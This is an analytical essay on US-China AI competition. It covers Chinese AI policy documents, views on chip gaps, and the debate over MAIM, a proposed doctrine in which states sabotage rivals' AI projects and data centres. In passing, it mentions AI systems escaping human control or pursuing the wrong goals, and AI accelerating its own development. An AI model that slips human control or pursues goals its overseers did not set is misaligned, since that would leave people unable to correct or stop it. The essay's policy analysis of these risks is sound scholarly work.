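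In July 2025, Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* had already described several races: one to innovate, and others to bring AI into the economy, national security agencies and other countries' technology. In September, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) called the competition a "diffusion marathon". It criticised national security circles for seeing a sprint to AGI that would be over within a few years, and called instead for a national strategy for putting AI to use. This criticism is evidence, from someone well placed to know, that people who advise on defence commonly thought of the competition as a sprint.

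Others doubted that America could control the pace. Ryan Hass, in the same Brookings collection as Edelman, argued that the 2022 controls had failed to throttle China's progress and had set off a national campaign for self-reliance. He conceded that China had wanted self-reliance long before the controls, but thought they had made the campaign larger and faster. He expected the two countries to run side by side for years, with neither gaining a decisive edge. Asia Society's 2026 critique, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, reports that the estimated gap in frontier models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while America was tightening its controls. Two or three months is at the low end of published estimates, and the trend can't show what would have happened without controls. A chip shortage may also take years to affect the gap, because developers can use stockpiled or smuggled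 chips for a while.

By early 2026, officials and executives agreed that America was ahead in models, mostly by months, and further ahead in chips. Sullivan and Amodei thought the lead could last if the government kept the chips from China, Sacks thought it could last if the world adopted American technology, and Hass thought it probably wouldn't last. None of them publicly expected China to gain the power to dictate terms within a year or two.

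Some Americans thought they were already losing on one measure, the practical use of AI. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) judged that China might be years ahead in using AI in ports, power grids, hospitals and factories. In July 2025, an analyst at CNAS, another Washington think tank, had warned that America would not win merely because OpenAI's models beat DeepSeek's on benchmarks (CNAS, 2025). If they were right, the danger to America was a gradual loss of economic and military strength. Sabotage would do little to prevent that loss, because destroying any single target would not set back a country that uses AI in thousands of factories and hospitals.

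## 2017 to early 2026: Chinese officials and experts describe a long competition

A central aim of Chinese policy for years has been to put AI to use in factories, ports and hospitals, which some Americans thought their own country was neglecting. This fits the second half of Mazarr's judgement, that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which diffusion and open models counted as much as raw capability. Official documents up to March 2026 and many Chinese experts support him. But developers who were short of chips, and military officers writing about future wars, were much more anxious about falling behind. China may also have been calm about AGI partly because it had no quick way to build it.

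### What the official documents imply

The State Council's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's most advanced by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and applications by 2030. The planners evidently thought that China was behind in 2017 and had 13 years to get ahead. They were also following Chinese technology companies, which had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

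In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington, Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi credited China with a "systematic leap" in its AI strength and listed its advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. But he also told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software.

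Xi wanted China to lead in AI, and both English versions of his remarks show this. Georgetown's translators have him urging China to "win superiority" in AI. The state's own version, which China Daily published in *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), is milder and gives the aim as a "first-mover advantage" and a "competitive edge".

Four months later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", set out how the government would measure progress. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The target for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices is over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and society. The targets are hard to check because the State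 Council did not explain whether 70 per cent meant people, companies or devices. They all concern the use of AI, and the same passage sets no goal for how good the best Chinese model should be and no date for AGI.

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan covers AGI in half a sentence. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners promise to encourage several kinds of AI research "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

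Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) described the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, noted that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI and suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind like a human's. She also noted that the government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for a single year, did not mention AGI. She concluded that officials thought AGI was worth researching but not urgent.

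The plan is just as cautious about computing power. The planners asked for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters and said suitable regions could expand their capacity "moderately". Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on one index.

The planners sounded more hopeful about the wider balance of power. They wrote that a "profound shift" was under way and gave China chances to act on its own initiative, though they also warned of growing threats from "hegemony and power politics". In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mainly hoped not to fall too far behind America. She was one of many researchers who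 noticed a new confidence. A government is unlikely to predict its own decline in a five-year plan, so the optimism proves little by itself. But if Chinese leaders did believe that their position would improve with time, they had good reason to wait, unlike Fearon's declining state.

### Why use could matter more than the best model

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the planning commission and the foreign ministry, made the case for patience in September 2025. In *China’s AI Strategy*, he compared American AI developers to Daoists seeking immortality. He wrote that the developers expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment, after which it will match or surpass the best experts in every field and keep improving itself. He thought Chinese AI was more like an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs. In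 his view, small gains in mines, ports, workshops, hospitals and "even battlefields" add up, and customers pay for them along the way.

The argument depends on the difference between what a model can do and how much work it does. In an invented example, one country's best model can do 50 per cent of the tasks in its economy, but only a quarter of companies use it, so AI does 12.5 per cent of the work. A rival country's best model can do 40 per cent of the tasks, and half of companies use it, so AI does 20 per cent. To catch up through better models alone, the first country would need one that could do 80 per cent of the tasks. This is why a government might prefer to spend its next billion on adoption.

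Di's argument also suits China's economy. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese industry at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) described a government that wanted AI to improve many industries at once, particularly through robots. Chinese factories already make the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need, and one company, Unitree, said it had built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thought American companies had some of the best software for robots but might struggle to produce the machines in such numbers.

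China planned to use AI everywhere, but by one estimate it was well behind the United States in its use of cloud computing, which is the easiest way for an ordinary company to use a large model. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina collection, cited a Chinese state-backed think tank's estimate that about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing took place in the cloud, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Chinese planners knew this and wanted more organisations to move to the cloud. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, warned in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that going all in on AI did not guarantee success, and her title refers to "a lot of hype". The Stimson Center's judgement that China might be years ahead in practical use may be right for ports and factories, but it is doubtful for offices.

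### How free models win users abroad

Di compared China's policy on open-weight models to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which Mao built up strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. Chinese developers were offering free models to the rest of the world, while American companies sold access to closed ones. Di thought that letting others "hitch a free ride" was drawing developers and whole countries to China's side and frustrating American hopes of a monopoly.

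A free model that runs on the user's own machines attracts developers who cannot afford an American subscription or do not want to send their data abroad. They adapt it to their language or industry and build software around it. Others build on their versions, and switching to another family of models then takes time and money. If enough developers make the same choice, their tools and habits become an informal standard, which chipmakers and cloud companies have reason to support. The AI Plus document directly promotes this process and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

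By April 2026 the early steps had worked. Chan reported that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that developers had made more new versions of Chinese models than of American ones. Airbnb's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Washington had also accepted part of the argument. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) found that both governments' action plans called for open models, which each could use to gain influence.

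The later steps are less certain, and Di's argument has a gap. He thought the contest would ultimately depend on who could collect data and cash from the six billion people outside China and the United States. But a free model that users download and run on their own computers gives its maker neither data nor cash. According to Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), the American researcher Nathan Lambert thought closed American models had an advantage here because their makers could learn from how customers used them, particularly in programming. Chan noted that American companies also earned far more from their models. Chinese companies would have to follow their free models with things people pay for, such as cloud services, cars and robots. Di did want to export cars and robots, at a loss if necessary, with help from state subsidies and diplomatic pressure.

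### Why a lag of months might be tolerable

If the main benefits of AI come from using it, a country loses little by having slightly older models. Installing AI throughout a power grid or a hospital system takes years. A model that arrives seven months late, the average lag Epoch AI estimates, delays a ten-year programme by about 6 per cent, and by less if the work can begin with an older model. Following is also cheaper, because the leader pays for the failed experiments and the follower can see which ones succeeded.

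Di was also patient because he suspected that AI would approach the American dream of superintelligence without ever reaching it. He expected investors to realise this by about 2030, when the bubble in American AI would burst. In the meantime, he thought, China could close the gap in chips, where he predicted a "strategic counterattack" within five years, while a shortage of electricity held back American data centres. He was right to point to electricity, since by Chan's figures China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years built the equivalent of the entire American power system.

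In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it was "better to slow down a bit" and that he did not want AI development to become an arms race. He warned that even a small difference between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and that the usual method of training models on human feedback would probably fail with superintelligence. He thought one country might be able to build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take international cooperation. The interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. The interview therefore shows what the authorities were happy to publish, but not necessarily what they believed.

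If an American company were visibly close to superintelligence, Di would have to give up his main reason for waiting, while Zeng would have a stronger reason to ask for restraint. By autumn 2026 Di's forecast already looked doubtful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI might already be starting to speed up its own development, because AI coding agents were doing so much of the engineering.

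A lag of months is tolerable only if progress stays steady enough that seven months does not become an enormous difference in ability, and if arriving second is nearly as good as arriving first in the uses that matter. That second condition holds for crop breeding but may not hold for finding security flaws in a rival's computer networks. The follower also needs access to the leader's models. Chan described American developers working together to stop distillation, and if they succeeded, or kept their best models private, Chinese companies would find it harder to stay close.

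### Chinese developers on chips and superintelligence

The people building China's models were often gloomier than the professors. In an interview in July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, warned people who were excited about Chinese open models that the gap with America might be widening. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. He explained that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

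Tang's remark is particularly good evidence of what he believed, because Zhipu, the company he founded, had gone public that same week and he had every reason to sound confident. Lin's employer also had nothing obvious to gain from his estimate. Spending figures support both men, though a developer might exaggerate a shortage to get help from the government. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent in 2025.

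Lambert heard similar worries in April 2026 when he visited Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and several other developers. Most teams trained their models on Nvidia chips and found Huawei's good enough only for running finished models. He expected Huawei to need years to catch up in training chips. He also thought that, over the next 12 months, the commonly accepted gap between American and Chinese models would grow to between six months and a year. But in June 2026 Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, dismissed concern about his company's lag and called the race a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*).

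Some Chinese companies were more ambitious than Di's essay suggested. In September 2025, the month the essay appeared, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and presented a roadmap to superintelligence. On this roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Wu had a commercial reason to present a grand vision, since he was speaking to potential customers for Alibaba's data centres. But he was still the head of one of China's largest technology companies, describing the goal that Di considered an American fantasy. Liang has also said publicly that he wants to create AGI.

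### Military writers and the fear of never catching up

The clearest signs of fear come from people who write about war. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines all 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The study combined a reading of every article with a software word count.

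The Chinese writers mainly compared China with the United States. Ninety of the articles mentioned it, and it came up more often than all other countries combined. Interest in AI was minimal until American developments prompted it. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy for keeping its military advantage through new technology, which Chinese strategists took to be largely about AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The White House published two reports on AI the same year, and some foreign analysts saw considerable similarities between them and China's 2017 plan. Most of the Chinese writers admired American military AI and wanted to catch up with it. Fewer discussed overtaking it, and one article placed China behind Russia and Israel in practical applications.

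Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at China's National Defence University and co-author of the most cited article in the collection, explained in 2016 why AI was different from earlier military technologies. He wrote that an army late to adopt machines could catch up by buying equipment, and one late to adopt computer networks could catch up gradually. With AI, "once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. This is close to the fear behind preventive action, since Hu imagined an irreversible loss of power. But his conclusion was mild. He told readers neither to be eager for quick success nor to sit still, and proposed that China develop its own military AI.

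The articles are weak evidence of what China's commanders think now. The collection ends in 2022, so it includes almost nothing written after ChatGPT. All of the articles were public, and people who write about military AI tend to be enthusiasts who want more research. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that rushing AI into the armed forces could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few others shared their caution. The study does show that some Chinese military writers worried about permanent inferiority years before AGI became a popular subject in Washington. The armed forces have kept AI a priority since then. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that the new five-year plan emphasised the move to what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare.

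### Conviction, necessity or posture?

Chinese officials may have talked about a long competition because they believed in it, in which case the policy should be older than China's chip shortage and continue after it ends. The shortage may instead have left them no choice, in which case China should begin to race for AGI once it has enough chips. Or they may have wanted to reassure or mislead foreigners, in which case the government should be telling its own officials and companies something different, or secretly paying for a large programme.

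The interest in practical uses began before the shortage. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, another collection of specialists' comments, Kristy Loke traced this interest to 2020, two years before the American chip controls, when Xi set out principles under which research was supposed to serve economic change. She concluded that Chinese leaders thought they could win the competition through adoption and did not need to race for AGI.

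The stress on efficiency and free models owes more to the shortage. Chan said efficiency is central to Chinese research "largely" out of necessity. Charles Sun, in DigiChina's collection on the five-year plan, described DeepSeek's free releases as a rational commercial bet for a company without much computing power, which happened to suit the state as well. Developers gave Lambert a similar explanation, saying they released their models to get noticed and find customers while they were still behind. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, stresses another motive, profit, and argues in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026) that Americans misunderstand how far it drives these companies. A company that gives its models away for commercial reasons can stop when those reasons change. Chorzempa pointed out that the five-year plan does not prevent developers such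 as Alibaba from keeping their models closed.

The policy was probably at least partly sincere. Ministries, banks and provinces use five-year plans to decide where to put their money, so a government that wrote a false one would mislead its own officials. Companies also act on the plans. Sun described how Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips even before the latest plan was final, because doing so had become practically a requirement for winning large government contracts. A secret AGI programme could exist alongside the public policy, but it would need a great many advanced chips, which China lacked.

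The government's conduct also suggests that it expects a long competition. Di mentions that in 2025 it rejected the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If it had expected the next year or two of computing power to decide who dominated the world, it would probably have bought every chip it could. But as with Trump's decision to sell the H200, there are other possible explanations. Chinese officials may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales or to hold out for better chips.

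China's focus on using AI probably comes from conviction, and much of its enthusiasm for cheap, free models comes from necessity. Its lack of urgency about AGI is harder to interpret, because China has never had enough computing power to show what it would do with a real chance of building AGI first. That may change, as Chan reported that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that Chinese chipmakers hoped to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. If the money and chips then go to a few huge training projects instead of thousands of factories and hospitals, necessity will have been the better explanation for the lack of urgency.

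### The dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing at all. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and Loke argued that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. They wrote that China's top leaders had never made AGI a national priority, that it was unclear whether those leaders even wanted it, and that there was no sign of a large state project to build it. They argued that the real race was among American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to oppose regulation at home.

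He went further in a 2026 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They largely agree, and think some of those actors probably believe the story while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They doubt that even the American government has raced consistently, because it kept loosening its chip controls. But they warn the story could come true if Chinese leaders hear it often enough and decide they have to race too.

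Critics of this view can point to Wu's roadmap and Liang's ambitions, which both originated in China. Companies can race without their government announcing a race, and Costigan thought Chinese policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it was useful and reasonably safe. Chorzempa found that the five-year plan and Trump's AI Action Plan had a good deal in common, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and call for faster progress in it. The Chinese planners also use military language, such as "storm heavily fortified positions".

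Chips provide another objection. Chan does not think AGI is Beijing's goal, but compares China's effort to build its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project. That effort fits either view, because a country that wanted AGI but lacked computing power would sensibly start with chips, and so would a country that only wanted to protect its economy from American sanctions.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, gave the most worrying interpretation. He thought Xi called for self-reliance in chips in April 2025 because Chinese leaders "likely" saw falling behind as an existential threat. He wrote that they increasingly believed the United States meant to reach AGI first, gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. "For Xi and the Politburo, game on for AI supremacy," he wrote. Triolo has no reason to exaggerate a Chinese threat, since he also wrote the Cairo Review essay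 that criticised American fears of losing an AGI race. If he is right, Chinese leaders were closer to fearing strategic disadvantage than Mazarr supposed.

But Triolo inferred this from a summary that does not mention AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read the same summary and was struck by how closely it resembled the Party's earlier statements on AI. She found no reference to language models, reasoning models or superintelligence. Calls for self-reliance in chips were also years old by then, so another one is poor evidence of a new fear.

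Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument holds up well as a description of Chinese state policy up to March 2026, but "almost entirely" is too strong once companies are included. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that a Chinese expert he met at a conference in Tokyo said there was some Chinese interest in AGI, but that it was not driving Party policy or most private investment. Kulacki works for an American group that campaigns for cooperation with China and does not name the expert, so the remark is weak evidence on its own. It does fit the published plans, and it allows for exceptions such as Wu and Liang.

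### What outsiders know about the top leadership

Nearly everything outsiders know about the April 2025 session comes from Xinhua's summary of a few hundred words. It names the expert who addressed the Politburo, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, but doesn't include his advice or the leaders' questions. Toner noted that Zheng works mainly on computer vision and pattern recognition, not on the large models that worried Washington. She took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in those models, but called the summary "only one brief glimpse" into the Party's thinking.

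The summary is also vague about which risks Xi meant. He spoke of "unprecedented" risks and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, observed that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". Xi could have been thinking of unemployment, political dissent, machines beyond human control or an American breakthrough, and each would call for a different policy.

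Published experts are an imperfect substitute for officials. Di meets officials regularly, but outsiders don't know whether they agree with him, and his call for a "land-grabbing" campaign abroad was advice he hoped they would take. Officers with Hu's fears may have more influence over a decision to use force than economists who write about adoption rates, but the officers' advice to the leadership is secret. The Politburo has held only one other study session on AI, in October 2018. Outsiders have no comparable account of what Xi told his colleagues about AI in the six and a half years between the sessions, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the United States cut off China's supply of advanced chips.

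## March 2025 to April 2026: would fear of falling behind lead to an attack?

What Chinese leaders privately believe about AI matters most if a government that feared falling behind would attack its rival. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicted that it would. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it build superintelligence alone, and they called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Over the next year, analysts at RAND and elsewhere debated whether this would happen and whether anyone should want it.

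### How MAIM would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument six months later. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could copy them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Other states could not trust it to hold back, which is the commitment problem in an extreme form. A lead of a few months might also grow much larger once AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion. Or the leading country might lose control of its AI, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

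The argument also requires sabotage to be feasible. Frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

The original paper concluded from this that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". In its account, a government would start by spying on its rival's projects. If it became alarmed, it could secretly corrupt training runs, and if that failed, it could damage the data centres. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would dare to bid for dominance.

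The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but under MAIM states threaten to act first rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM is a recommendation as well as a forecast. Its supporters think states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway and would be safer with some rules. They want governments to agree on a series of increasingly serious steps, to discuss which kinds of AI research would provoke them, and eventually to allow inspections. They also want governments not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

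China's conduct up to early 2026 gave little support to the forecast that fear of falling behind would lead to an attack. It was far behind in computing power, but its known response was to make more chips and use the ones it had efficiently. A supporter of MAIM can answer that a shortage of chips is not yet the kind of disadvantage described in the paper. If so, nobody can test the forecast until some country is close to superintelligence.

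### Objections from RAND, and a reply

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, wrote an early critique of MAIM, which Mazarr summarised in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubted the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that any government would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable AI project from an intolerable one.

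Even a credible threat of attack might not deter a country from pursuing AI. A country that gives up its AI programme out of fear loses roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose the programme is worth 100 to its government and the chance of a crippling attack is 80 per cent. Stopping is worth nothing and carrying on is worth 20 on average, so the government will carry on unless the attack would also destroy something else worth more than 25.

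The RAND critics worried most about war through misjudgement. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, so it would have good reason to hurry and to hide its work. Its rival would therefore have good reason to strike early. The critics called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

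Others raised similar doubts. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it is harder to observe a rival's progress reliably than the MAIM paper admits. MIRI, a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, accepts in *Refining MAIM* that states will respond, but questions whether sabotage could really hold up progress. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and a colleague, Oscar Delaney, also pointed out that America and China were probably only months apart, which made it doubtful that either could gain a decisive advantage.

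Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened governments towards early attacks either way. They also denied that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. In AI, they would treat the start of a recursion as the warning sign. They said that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. A rival that carried on regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

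They are right that MAIM did not create the fear of a rival's superintelligence, but this does not show that a doctrine of sabotage would calm it. They also say that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, and that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company that blames faulty cooling for a ruined training run won't know it has been warned. A saboteur who wants to send a warning has to be identifiable, and then risks retaliation.

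The two sides also disagree about targets partly because they have different aims in mind. Destroying a country's AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but one well-placed insider might be able to delay a single company's best project by several months. RAND's objection therefore gives strong reason to doubt that threats could hold back superintelligence for years, but much less reason to doubt that somebody will try sabotage.

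### A one-in-four chance?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), later set out the argument as three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and put his own odds on each. He assumes for simplicity that America leads and China does the sabotaging, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't compete.

| Claim | Odds | Main reason to believe it | Main reason to doubt it |
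|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow very fast once AI does AI research | Even superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | China would not trust America to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, and might expect to catch up quickly by copying or theft |
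| If so, America will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Work could continue at protected sites, or Washington might think China was bluffing |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent. The first two imply a 42 per cent chance of a Chinese campaign that sets America back at least six months. That is surprisingly high, but Delaney's list of possible actions starts with cyberattacks and hired criminals who cut cables, and he thinks they become much less likely as the list moves through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions. His odds also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and America does not back down. Those cases are the most likely to end in a major war.

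These are one person's guesses, but the essay helps show where people disagree. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. Di Dongsheng, who talks of Daoists seeking immortality, is a good example. Delaney points out that if the doubters are wrong, China could stay calm until very late, then discover that it is losing and has few peaceful options left.

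If a government wants MAIM to work, Delaney advises building data centres far from cities and military bases, and stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what it is doing. If it would rather race, Delaney advises protecting its data centres and learning to spread training across many sites. An American government seems very unlikely to deliberately leave its most valuable technology easier to steal, so the stable version of MAIM looks a long way off.

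### Mazarr's case for calm

In his February 2026 essay, Mazarr rejects the assumptions about AI's future on which MAIM depends. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Where it does bring gains, people will still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products, which will probably take years. He also thinks developers will need new methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven. If he is right, no country will ever be able to impose absolute dominance all at once, and rivals will have no obvious moment to attack.

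Mazarr accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, but he spends only two sentences on what each side currently believes. For China, he relies on "most reports" of official perceptions without naming any. In the same sentence, he moves from officials to experts, who may think differently.

The evidence available at the time only partly supports his view of the United States. Trump's decision to sell H200 chips fits that view, but most officials thought the US lead depended on the right policy.

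On China, the official documents and Di's essay support Mazarr, but some developers and military writers were more anxious, and Triolo thought the Politburo was too. So there is good evidence that Mazarr is right about what Chinese officials published and did, but it is much less certain that he is right about what they feared.

He accepts that he could be wrong if "a single, profound threshold" appeared and forced one or both sides to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. He thinks this unlikely, and expects leaders to see that progress is gradual and that attacks would be impractical. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a recursion would be such a threshold, and Rendall and colleagues later argued that AI might already be starting to speed up its own development. Progress may also shock a president who hears about it in one briefing, even if it looks gradual to engineers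 who follow it every week.

Mazarr expected a series of "threat moments" to come first, possibly within months. In these, criminals or terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen or attack infrastructure, or an AI system would cause harm on its own. Sabotaging another country's data centres would not help prevent most of them.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

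- America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and America would show restraint in using its own new capabilities.
- America would gather much better intelligence on AI progress in China and elsewhere, so that surprises became rarer.
- It would keep investing in AI and in its practical use, to avoid falling decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry and its society harder to damage, by dispersing and hiding important sites, defending them, keeping spare capacity, and strengthening infrastructure and cybersecurity.

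He considers resilience the most important. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could get away with a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes a normal instrument of policy. Mueller reached a similar conclusion with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which also draws on Cold War experience and proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

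Resilience may remove a rival's milder options for attack first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a frightened rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Resilience would solve this problem only if it also made missile attacks pointless, for instance because work could resume quickly elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a developer could achieve this soon without losing ground to competitors.

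Mazarr admits that the promise not to attack is also weak on its own, because the two governments trust each other so little. But his plan has an advantage over MAIM because America could begin most of it alone and would benefit even if his forecast of gradual progress proved wrong.

### What the models assume

Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically when two rivals would restrain themselves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to AGI*, which RAND published in late 2025, models two countries that each decide whether to speed up AGI development. Each country weighs the benefits it expects from being first against the risks, which include losing control of AGI, its misuse by amateurs to make new weapons of mass destruction, and war between great powers. Each may speed up because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. Both may also decide that the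 risks outweigh the benefits, which would make cooperation possible.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the two countries as able to sabotage each other. In a small example with invented scores, each country gets 3 points if neither commits sabotage and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country gains a point by committing sabotage whatever its rival does, so both do it and get 2 points instead of 3. In Root's basic model, the two countries likewise sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

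Root then added repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs to the model, and each addition made the rivalry worse. Cooperation became possible only when the model included growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. In the invented example, suppose each country that commits sabotage also adds to a shared danger that takes 2 points from both countries. A country that commits sabotage then gains 1 point but loses 2, so both are better off leaving each other alone.

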